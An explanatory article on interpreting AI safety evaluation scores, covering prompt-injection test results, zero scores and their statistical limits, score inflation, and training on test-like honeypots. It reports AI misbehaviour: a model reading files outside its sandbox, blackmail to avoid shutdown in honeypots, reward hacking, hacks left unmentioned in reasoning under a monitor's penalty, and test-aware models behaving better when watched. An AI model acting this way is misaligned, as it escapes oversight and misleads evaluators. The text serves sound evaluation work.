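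Still, combining the two results would hide the more worrying one. If single requests got 95% of the weight, perhaps because most exchanges are short, the model without a system prompt would score 97.3%. Even if those weights matched real use exactly, the score would be a poor guide, because a person who talks to a chatbot at length about self-harm may be in much greater danger than most other users.

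The system prompt seems to make a real difference in long conversations, since the margins of error around 60% and 94% don't overlap. Anthropic leaves out the system prompt in such tests to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly. A company that builds its own product on Fable 5.1 can't assume it will get the consumer app's 94%, so it should start from the 60% and test again with its own instructions and safeguards. Because the margin of error is 14 points, the test also doesn't show whether Fable 5.1 is better or worse than Claude Opus 5, which scored 69%.

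A small change in an overall rate can also come mainly from one area. Across 16 areas of harmful single requests, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time without a system prompt, compared with 96.34% for Opus 5. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to requests about illegal drugs. If all 16 areas counted equally, the rate for that area would have dropped by more than 13 points. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the responses it marked as harmful discouraged drug use, so the drop may look worse than it is. But a company that runs a drug advice service would still want to know about it, and would be unlikely to look for it after seeing an overall difference of 1.67 points.

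### Company grades and their weakest domains

High grades can also offset low ones when whole companies are graded. The latest *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute in July 2026, gives six domains equal weight. Every company got its lowest grade, sometimes tied with other domains, in existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

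| Company | Overall grade | Score | Lowest domain grade | Domains with that grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | 1 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | 1 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | 1 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | 2 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | 3 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | 4 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | 5 |

In Anthropic's overall C+, a B+ for information sharing and a B for governance offset a D+ for existential safety. This is reasonable if the index is meant to measure general diligence, but much harder to defend if it is meant to measure how well a company is prepared for the worst outcomes, because publishing a model's instructions does not make up for having no plan to control a far more capable one. The reviewers found that even the three leading companies had "no explicit safety strategy" for existential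 safety.

Grading each company by its worst domain would instead hide how many domains it failed. Six of the nine would get an F, including both Meta, which failed one domain, and Mistral, which failed five. The domain grades are more useful than either the average or the worst grade. For example, Meta has a higher overall grade than Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, but in current harms it got a D- and they each got a C-. A buyer who cared mostly about current harms could reasonably rank Meta below them. First place depends less on how the domains are weighted, since no company has a higher letter grade than Anthropic in any domain.

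Small differences in the overall scores mean very little. Z.ai is 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, although the two have the same letter grade in five domains and Alibaba Cloud has the higher grade in the sixth. This is possible because the institute averages the scores behind the letters, which can differ between companies with the same letter. If it had averaged the published letters instead, Alibaba Cloud would have been ahead by 0.68 to 0.57. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points.

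The institute publishes all six domain grades, so readers can look behind the overall average, but they can't see how a domain grade was reached because each reviewer decides how to weight the evidence and the individual grades are confidential. eWeek put the top grade of C+ in its headline. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the reviewers' finding that companies had weakened important commitments, including promises to pause development. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, yet Anthropic got a B- for its safety framework, the highest grade of the nine.

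## What a score of zero shows

Suppose the email agent's team tests linked web pages and no attack succeeds, so the new row in its coverage table shows 0%. A zero can arise in four ways, and only one of them is reassuring, so managers could be wrong to conclude that web pages are safe.

| Reason for the zero | How the team could check |
|---|---|
| The agent resists this class of attack | Rule out the other three reasons |
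| The team made too few attempts | Calculate which success rates the zero rules out |
| The attacks were too weak | Try them on an agent known to be vulnerable, then bring in better testers |
| Nobody tested the class, and a blank became a zero | Look up the number of attempts |

Untested cases can look like zeros even in a carefully prepared table. An outside partner of Anthropic was testing Claude Fable 5.1 in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) when, in one of thousands of trials, the model read files outside it. The partner then searched for earlier cases and found that Claude Fable 5 had done the same thing, which had gone unnoticed because nobody had looked for it. No such case is recorded for Claude Opus 5, but the partner had fixed the hole in the sandbox before testing that model, so nobody knows what Opus 5 would have done otherwise.

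### What a run of failures can rule out

The number of attempts is the easiest of these problems to handle, because it has an exact answer. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely such a run of failures becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce the run less than 5% of the time. The 95% upper limit is therefore the value of p that solves this equation:

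(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Unless the test is very small, p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit | Chance of a success in 200 more attempts, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 129 | 2.3% | 99% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 95% |
| 1,290 | 0.23% | 37% |

The 95% in the third row follows from the equation. If the true rate is at the limit for 200 attempts, an attacker who also makes 200 attempts has a 5% chance of failing every time, and so a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero. But a rate of 0.35% would also produce 200 failures in a row about half the time, and at that rate the attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in 200 attempts.

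The formula also shows how large a test needs to be. Ruling out a success rate of 10% takes 29 failures in a row, ruling out 1% takes 299, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, the upper limit is about 4.6/n, or 2.3% for 200 attempts.

When a team has to use a score of zero in a calculation, entering the upper limit is safer than entering zero. The email agent passed when the team entered zero for the 20 failed web-page attacks, because the top of the range for its score was 9.6%, below the managers' 10% threshold. If the team enters the upper limit of 13.9% instead, the top of the range rises to 11.0% and the agent fails. The team would need 72 web-page attacks without a success to bring the top of the range back under 10%.

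### When the formula is too optimistic

The equation assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the team's 200 web-page attacks are 20 ideas in ten wordings each. If the agent's reaction depends on the idea and hardly at all on the wording, the team has in effect made only 20 attempts, and the limit rises from 1.5% to 13.9%. Most tests fall between these two extremes, so the number of different scenarios matters as well as the number of attempts.

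The equation also assumes that the testers drew their attacks at random from those the agent will meet in use, which is impossible because future attacks don't exist yet. The resulting estimate of risk may be too low, because criminals may have an idea that the testers lacked, or too high, because testers often have advantages that criminals don't. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

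A score of zero can mislead even after many attempts if those attempts were filtered first. In one of Anthropic's coding tests in September 2026, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and no attack on it succeeded, which would imply an upper limit of 0.11% on the attack success rate. But Anthropic's safety filters had diverted about 64% of the requests to Claude Opus 4.8, where all the successful attacks happened. The requests left for Fable 5.1 may have been easier to resist.

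### Classes that nobody tested

Now suppose the team has tested some classes of attack so thoroughly that their true success rate is certainly zero, but hasn't tested others. Let u be the share of real attacks that fall in the untested classes, and q the unknown success rate there. The overall rate is (1 − u) × 0 + u × q = u × q. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate could be anything from 0 to u. If 20% of real attacks fall in untested classes, the overall rate is between 0% and 20%.

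More attempts on the tested classes can't narrow this range, because they provide no information about q. The next table assumes that u is 20% and that every attempt fails.

| Attempts on the tested classes | 95% limit for those classes | Upper end of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 21.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 20.1% |
| 200,000 | 0.0015% | 20.0% |

Fifty attempts on the untested classes would lower the upper end of the overall rate far more if they all failed. The limit for those classes would be 5.8%, and the upper end of the overall rate would drop from 21.2% to about 2.4%. A team with time for only a few more tests should therefore test a class that has no attempts yet.

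The 20% is a guess, and it would rise if attackers discovered the gap. Results for tested classes aren't a safe basis for guessing q either. VentureBeat summarised Claude Opus 4.6's coding result as a 0% success rate across 200 attempts, but attackers broke the same model in most computer-use scenarios.

Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, shows that a model can do well on a whole set of tests and still have a weakness they don't cover. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's system card supports this, with similar or better results on every prompt injection test it reports, but it also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the weakness concerns text that staff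 paste in themselves. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists pasted text among the differences from Opus 5.

If no reported test had a worse result, the reported tests can't have captured this weakness. Anthropic, to its credit, disclosed it anyway, but a buyer who read only the test results would have missed it. The email agent has the same gap. None of the team's five classes includes an outsider's instructions that an employee pastes into the chat window, for example when asking for a summary of a paragraph from a supplier's email.

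### Why a confidence interval leaves the gap out

Many benchmarks now publish confidence intervals, but these usually don't allow for untested attacks. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 language models on ten scenarios, each with three levels of defence. A scenario is a snapshot of an agent's work into which the tester inserts an attack. The researchers collected 194,331 attacks from 947 people who played a hacking game, and kept the 210 best. Each model gave 3,150 responses, five for each combination of attack, scenario and defence. Its score is the average success of the attacks, from 0 to 1.

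The confidence interval around this score comes from a method called the bootstrap. For each combination, a program draws five responses at random from the original five, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the score, and repeats the whole procedure many times. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalculated scores.

The attacks and scenarios stay the same in every round, so the interval shows how much the score would move if someone ran the same attacks again. It doesn't measure how the score would change with an eleventh scenario or an attack that none of the players thought of. The interval is good enough for comparing models on one fixed benchmark, which is what Bazinska and colleagues wanted. They checked separately that the ranking changes little with a different choice of scenarios, and they acknowledge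 that the benchmark may have blind spots.

This kind of interval is useless for a score of zero. If every recorded response scored zero, every redrawn sample would also be all zeros, and the interval would run from 0% to 0% regardless of the number of attempts. A team with no successes should use the 3/n limit instead and list the untested classes next to it.

### Claude Opus 5 in the browser

The most widely reported recent score of zero comes from the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, in which Anthropic reports that no prompt injection succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder covered the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but the article explained that the zero holds only with "auto mode" turned on.

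Auto mode combines two safeguards. One checks incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it, and the other blocks actions that look dangerous. Anthropic ran the models in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, and allowed ten attempts in each scenario. A program checked whether each attack had worked. Anthropic selected scenarios in which the attack always reached the model, so a score of zero can't be due to attacks the model never received.

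| Model, with thinking on | Scenarios broken without safeguards | Scenarios broken with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

The results without safeguards show that the attacks can work, since they succeeded in more than half of the scenarios against Mythos 5 and against Opus 4.8. They also show that much of the reason for the zero is auto mode, which brought Mythos 5 to the same 0 out of 129 as Opus 5, even though Mythos 5 was far weaker on its own. Attacks got past Opus 5 alone in only 11 scenarios, and a safeguard that stops 11 attacks out of 11 could still miss up to 24% of such attacks. The drop from 71 to 0 for Mythos 5 is much better evidence that auto mode works against this set of attacks.

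Ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios makes 1,290 attempts, for which the upper limit would be 0.23% if the attempts were independent. But attempts within a scenario were far from independent. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or about 48. If these successes had fallen at random, they would have occurred in about 40 scenarios, but they occurred in only 11, because an attack that worked once in a scenario tended to work again. It is safer to count scenarios, which gives an upper limit of 2.3% for the chance that an attack would succeed within ten attempts in a new scenario of the same kind.

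The risk also depends on which safeguards a customer uses. Without any, attacks against Opus 5 succeeded 3.70% of the time with thinking on and 4.30% with thinking off. Claude Cowork always checks incoming material, even when auto mode is off, but Anthropic's test did not include Cowork with auto mode off, so customers who use that setting have no measured rate. A customer who builds a separate product on Opus 5 should start from the results without safeguards.

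A bigger limitation is that the attacks were apparently developed against an older model. Anthropic had introduced a set of 129 browser scenarios with the previous model, Opus 4.8, using attacks that professional testers had developed against the still older Opus 4.7. Anthropic warned that such attacks might miss weaknesses specific to other models. The results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards are identical in both system cards, so the July test apparently used the same attacks. The July card lists the browser test among its tests with adaptive attackers, but the test was static for Opus 5 because the attackers had adapted to a different model.

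In September Anthropic tested Opus 5 again on 110 browser scenarios, and again no attack succeeded with auto mode on. Without safeguards, 2.09% of attempts succeeded, in 7 scenarios. The attacks in both tests came from work against Opus 4.7, so it would be wrong to add the tests together and claim 239 scenarios without a failure. In the September retest, one attack got through auto mode in a Fable 5 session that had switched to Opus 4.8, so auto mode can fail, though it rarely did in these tests.

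A live contest would have been a harder test. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan ran a one-week contest in which experts attacked the model directly for prize money. The contest for Opus 5 was still being prepared when the July card came out.

The zero supports only the claim that, with auto mode on, attacks of the kind that professionals devised against Opus 4.7 rarely succeed against Opus 5 in Claude Cowork's browser. It doesn't extend to other surfaces. Even with the check on incoming material turned on, attackers in the July tests broke Opus 5 in 4 of 40 coding scenarios and 1 of 14 computer-use scenarios. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, similarly distinguishes between preventing prompt injection in general, which he considers impossible, and blocking specific cases, which he says developers are getting much better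 at. The browser results fit his second point well, but one of his readers disputed the first, arguing that a different kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart.

### How much difference an adaptive attacker makes

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares static and adaptive attacks on agents protected by seven published defences. It takes the highest success rate that any attack reached against each defence and averages these rates. On one small model, Qwen3-4B, the average was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a second, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against three defences that had looked strong against static attacks.

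Part of this gap may come from the study's design. He et al. ran the static attacks on 420 cases, but adaptive attacks require so many resources that they ran those on only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable. A defence that failed in 21 of the 420 cases would have a failure rate of 5%, but if all 21 were among the chosen 40, its failure rate there would be 52.5% without any adaptation. Taking the highest of several rates also inflates the result more when each rate is based on only 40 cases. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of the gap is due to adaptation.

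The direction of the result is still believable. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, even though most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

Anthropic's September coding tests provide a cleaner comparison because only the attacker changed. Gray Swan made a stronger version of its automated attacker by training it for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 scenarios. Both versions had 200 attempts per scenario. "Probes" in the table refers to the safeguard that checks incoming material.

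| Model, with thinking on | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The earlier attacker made 8,000 attempts against each model, so the low rates in the first column weren't caused by too few attempts. No formula based on the number of attempts would have predicted a rise from 2.68% to 90.93%. The ranking also changed. Fable 5.1 had the worst result against the earlier attacker and the best against the stronger one once the probes were on, although Opus 4.8 answered many of its requests.

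These rates don't predict how often real attacks would succeed, because Gray Swan had trained the stronger attacker on the scenarios in the test, and Anthropic regards it as a stress test well beyond what it expects from real attackers. But the comparison shows that a low success rate for one attacker is weak evidence of a low rate for another. Browser tests of Opus 4.8 had shown the same problem. The attack success rate was near zero on Anthropic's previous browser test, but 31.5% without safeguards after professional testers found new attacks in more complex web environments.

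Even a crowd of human attackers produces mostly weak attacks. The attacks that Bazinska and colleagues released publicly scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.56 for the 210 they kept. A developer who tested only with the public set would get a much more flattering result.

Incorrect test settings can also make a model look safer than it is. Gray Swan discovered that thinking was on in some of its runs labelled "without thinking". Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.39% of the mislabelled computer-use runs. The September card reported a rate of 3.57% with the correct setting, although that test also counted answers from fallback models.

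A low rate from a strong adaptive test can therefore be better evidence than a zero from a static one. He and colleagues report that six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded against their own defence at average rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models. A buyer should probably trust that result more than a rival's 0% against a fixed list of attacks, though ideally someone other than the defence's designers would repeat the test.

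### When a zero is good enough

A score of zero can justify deployment if the company knows which attack classes the agent will face and has tested all of them. This is easier for an agent with few features that attackers can exploit. If the email agent's team can't test linked web pages or saved notes in time, it can switch both features off, which removes those two attack classes. An agent that browses the open web, runs code and remembers past sessions can be attacked in so many ways that some will always be untested.

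The testers should also be at least as capable as the attackers the company expects. They should know which safeguards are in place and have time to revise their attacks after each failure. A zero is good evidence that the safeguards work if the same testers can break a comparable agent without them. If the testers fail against both agents, the zero is weak evidence, because they may lack the skill to find flaws that exist.

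The certainty the company needs depends on how much harm one successful attack could do. Suppose it expects 500 malicious web pages a year and has a score of zero from 200 good, independent attempts. If the true success rate were at the upper limit of 1.5%, seven or eight attacks a year would succeed. If each one cost $200 in staff time to put right, the yearly loss would be about $1,500, and few managers would delay a release over that. If each one could expose customer records at a cost of $2 million, the yearly loss could be about $15 million, and the company would need a much larger test or an agent with no access to the records. A firm that uses Opus 5 with auto mode only to summarise public web pages is in a position like the first, but its risk moves closer to the second if it also connects the agent to its bank account.

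Monitoring after release can catch what the tests missed. Anthropic says that outside evaluators rather than its internal tests caught the recent incidents in which its models went beyond their permitted environments. But a monitoring record with zero incidents has the same weaknesses as a test score of zero. If monitoring detects a share d of successful attacks, and it has detected none after n independent attacks, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3/(n × d). After 3,000 attacks with a monitor that catches half of the successes, the limit is 0.2%. The company can estimate d by sending the agent harmless attacks and measuring the share of successful ones that the monitor detects. It also needs someone on duty who can act on an alarm, for example by stopping the email agent from opening links until the team has found the cause.

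## What happens when a score becomes a target

The email agent's team measured its 5.4% before anyone had much reason to push the number down. Suppose the managers now promise the team a bonus for every point the score falls. The team might make the agent safer, but it might also tune the agent to the 200 emails in the test or quietly drop attachments from the list. The score falls in every case, so the managers would need other evidence to tell which one happened. If the score improves by more than the agent's security does, the difference is called score inflation.

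The American psychologist Donald Campbell described this problem in the 1970s. He argued that the more a society relies on a statistic for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the statistic, and the more it will distort the activity it tracks. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Officers could inflate it by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including some that the burglar had probably not committed, which corrupted the justice process as well as the statistic.

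The economist Charles Goodhart reached a similar conclusion from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks looked for the measure of the money supply that had the most stable relationship with national income, and set targets for it. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart's law holds that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, calls the law a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This version is too strong if taken literally, because a measure can lose only some of its value.

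Some of the breakdown may have been bad luck. A bank that picks the most stable of several relationships will tend to pick one that has been luckier than the others, and that luck may not last. *Goodhart's law* adds that the authorities who set a target also want to report success, so they may ignore manipulation. An AI developer that tests its own model has the same temptation.

### How effort leaves the task that nobody measures

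Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how a target can do damage even when nobody cheats and the measurement is accurate. In their model, a worker divides time among several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. If the employer pays a bonus for a measured task, the worker gives up potential bonus pay with every hour spent on an unmeasured one.

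Suppose one engineer protects the email agent on two surfaces, the inbox and the saved notes, but the company can test only the inbox. Protection on each surface is ten times the square root of the weekly hours spent on it, so each extra hour helps less than the one before. On a fixed salary, the engineer works 32 hours a week and splits them evenly between the two, as the managers ask. With a bonus for the inbox score, the engineer works 36 hours and spends all of them on the inbox.

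| Pay | Hours (inbox, notes) | Inbox protection | Notes protection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 16, 16 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Bonus for the inbox only | 36, 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Equal bonus for both | 18, 18 | 42 | 42 | 85 |

The bonus for the inbox raises the measured result by half but lowers total protection by a quarter, even though the engineer works harder. The result in the last row is possible only with a test of the saved notes. Without one, the managers do better to pay a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the same conclusion for jobs where an important task can't be measured. They apply it to teachers, because pupils' basic skills are easier to test than their curiosity or creative thinking.

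The result changes if work on the measured task also helps with the other one. If each hour on the inbox protects the saved notes as much as a quarter of an hour spent on the notes themselves, the 36 hours count as nine hours for the notes. That gives the notes 30 points of protection and brings the total to 90, compared with about 85 under the fixed salary. So whether the bonus is harmful or useful depends on how much protection the notes get from work on the inbox, which people can measure.

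### A second test that nobody prepared for

Decades of evidence on this question come from schools, because many governments reward or punish them for test results. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) studied a large, poor urban district in the United States that had replaced one standardised test with another. Three years after the change, the researchers gave the old test to a sample of third-grade classes whose teachers no longer had a reason to prepare for it.

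| Year | Mathematics test | Were teachers preparing for it? | Average grade equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old | Yes | 4.3 |
| 1987 | New | Not yet | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New | Yes | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old, given by the researchers | No longer | 3.7 |

A grade equivalent of 4.3 is the typical result of a pupil three months into fourth grade, and 3.7 is that of a pupil seven months into third grade, about half a year of schooling earlier. The last row suggests that pupils scored about half a year higher on whichever test their teachers expected. Anyone who saw only the official results would have concluded that pupils suddenly got worse in 1987 and then recovered.

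Pupils may have tried less hard on a test that the researchers brought in, which would explain part of the final drop. But scores fell by the same amount in 1987, when the test was official. A bigger limitation is that these figures cover one subject in one district.

*The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) uses a different second test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Kentucky rewarded and penalised schools for their results on its own test. A sample of the state's pupils also took NAEP, a federal test that produces no results for individual schools, so teachers have little to gain by preparing for it. The table shows the improvement in mathematics from 1992 to 1996 in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread.

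| Grade | Gain on the state test | Gain on NAEP | Share of the gain that appeared on NAEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 0.61 | 0.17 | 28% |
| Eighth | 0.52 | 0.13 | 25% |

The average Kentucky fourth-grader of 1996 would have been at about the 73rd percentile in 1992 on the state mathematics test, but at about the 57th on NAEP. Some of the difference could be real learning that NAEP missed, because two mathematics tests never cover exactly the same material. That is unlikely to explain most of it, since Kentucky had partly modelled its test on NAEP.

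Inflation can also distort comparisons between groups. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that the gap between white pupils and black and Hispanic pupils was shrinking fast on the state test but growing slightly on NAEP.

Both the district study and the state comparisons rely on a second test of the same subject that nobody had a reason to prepare for. If pupils have learned the subject, they should improve on both tests. The method works best when it compares gains rather than score levels, because pupils who never try hard on NAEP lower its results every year without changing the trend.

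### Teaching the subject, teaching the format and cheating

A teacher can raise scores in several ways, and they have different effects on the second test.

| What the teacher does | Official test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches fractions in many forms | Rises | Rises |
| Drills the one form in which the test presents fractions | Rises | Changes little |
| Drops geometry because the test leaves it out | Rises | May fall, if it includes geometry |
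| Gives pupils the answers | Rises | Doesn't change |

Only the last of these is plainly cheating. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched Chicago's test results for classes that had both a sudden jump in scores that vanished the next year and suspicious blocks of identical answers. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms a year.

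The line between drilling and cheating can be hard to draw. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors earned money according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and some taught the answers to questions on the final test. An outside evaluator with no stake in the scores discovered this. Those contractors said in their defense that their contract defined the goal as a higher score on that test. Most observers found teaching the answers scandalous, but they disagreed about whether contractors could use similar questions from other tests.

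Kentucky tested pupils with written answers and portfolios of their work, on the theory that a good enough test is worth teaching to, but its gains mostly didn't appear on NAEP. There is better evidence for the more modest claim that targets can raise real learning while also inflating scores. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2011) studied the 2002 US law that made every state hold schools accountable for test results, comparing states where this was new with states that already did it. Where accountability was new, fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP were about 0.23 standard deviations higher by 2007 than they would otherwise have been, but reading scores did not improve. Drilling for state tests is a poor explanation for the mathematics gain, because NAEP is a separate test.

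A rising official score is therefore weak evidence of learning, but it doesn't show that no learning took place. If a manager promises a bonus and the email agent's score then falls from 5.4% to 2%, the manager should expect some real improvement and use a fresh test to find out how much.

### Training a model on cases like the test

An AI developer can train a model for a test much more intensively than any teacher can drill a class. Most of the 210 safety benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review use fixed data, so developers can easily generate thousands of similar cases and train on them.

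*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when Anthropic did this. Its researchers had built honeypots, fictional scenarios in which a model can reach its goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each copy misbehaved, on average, across three honeypots (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). The amounts are in tokens, the pieces of words that models process.

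| Additional training | Amount | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The models in the fourth and fifth rows look equally good on the honeypot score, so a buyer who saw only that score couldn't tell them apart. Kutasov and colleagues also used an automated audit that tested for a much wider range of bad behaviour. Training on scenarios like the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure, although its training material looked much less like the honeypots. In that material, a human faces the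 dilemma and the AI only gives advice, in an ordinary conversation without tools.

This is the school researchers' method, with the audit as the second test. Training on the honeypots inflates the score, and the honeypots also stop working as a warning. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

A comparison of two released models provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. Anthropic trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the honeypot-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

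The experiment doesn't prove that broad training always works. When the researchers left out the step in which a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. The quality of the examples mattered at least as much as how different they were from the test. Other broad material helped less. In another experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers also compared many versions of their training data on the same honeypots. The best version's result will be partly due to luck, as with the central banks' chosen measures, so the audit result deserves more weight than the 1%.

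Kutasov and colleagues defend direct training for narrow faults, such as a model's weakness to one particular jailbreak. If the test covers everything the developer wants to fix, the training doesn't need to carry over to anything else. The email agent's team could reasonably train the agent on malicious attachments, as long as the team doesn't present the lower rate for attachments as evidence about how the agent handles web pages. The coverage table should have another column showing whether anyone trained the agent on similar cases.

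Researchers keep finding new failures when they test new scenarios. A year after the blackmail study, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) returned to the subject in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, which describes frontier models sabotaging code, mislabelling, assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers. Repeating the blackmail test alone would not have revealed these failures.

### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

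A model that is rewarded during training for completing tasks may find a way to collect the reward without doing the work. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines this behavior, called reward hacking, as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, a coding model might write a program that does nothing but return the answers the checks expect. Models often write out their reasoning before they act, so one way to catch hacks is to search that reasoning for mentions of them.

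That makes mentions a tempting target. Google once applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning by accident, and Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the result to explain why the company doesn't penalise what its models write there. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The run was small and contributed to no released model. Over the course of training:

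- terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning
- features of the solutions that usually go with hacking became 26% more frequent
- the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

If hacks had also risen by 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260, the number the model mentioned would have fallen from 888 to 801, while the number it did not mention would have risen from 112 to 459. A monitor that counted mentions would have recorded a slight improvement, and one that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large one.

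Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty no longer affected the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking in the other run. This doesn't show that the model set out to hide anything, because training favours whatever earns more reward, and under the penalty a hack earned more when the reasoning didn't mention it.

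A better measure would count the hacks themselves. Efroni plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one, whatever the model writes about it. This solves the problem for the planted shortcuts, though a developer could train against those too. Efroni therefore also examines whether instructions can prevent kinds of hacking they don't describe.

Reward hacking may be getting rarer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Given the Google result, the first thing to check is whether the testers counted cheating or only signs of it.

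### Models that recognise a test

AI developers want to know how a model behaves in ordinary use, so they would prefer tests that the model can't tell apart from it. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was significantly more likely than its predecessors to say it was being tested. Its internal activity also appears to differ between most tests and real use.

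Reading a model's reasoning won't always show that it is aware of being tested or graded. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the models often have this awareness without writing it down. Awareness of a grader increased during training and was lower in settings that resembled real use.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will be too good even if nobody trained it on the test's contents. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test cases as tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves 10% of the time in the other test cases and in real use. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 2%, while its real rate is 10%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 2% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 10%.

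Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour, so the real gap is probably much smaller than in this example. But a buyer can't work out the size of the gap from the score, so the developer has to measure it, for instance by suppressing the model's internal signs of recognition and testing again, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

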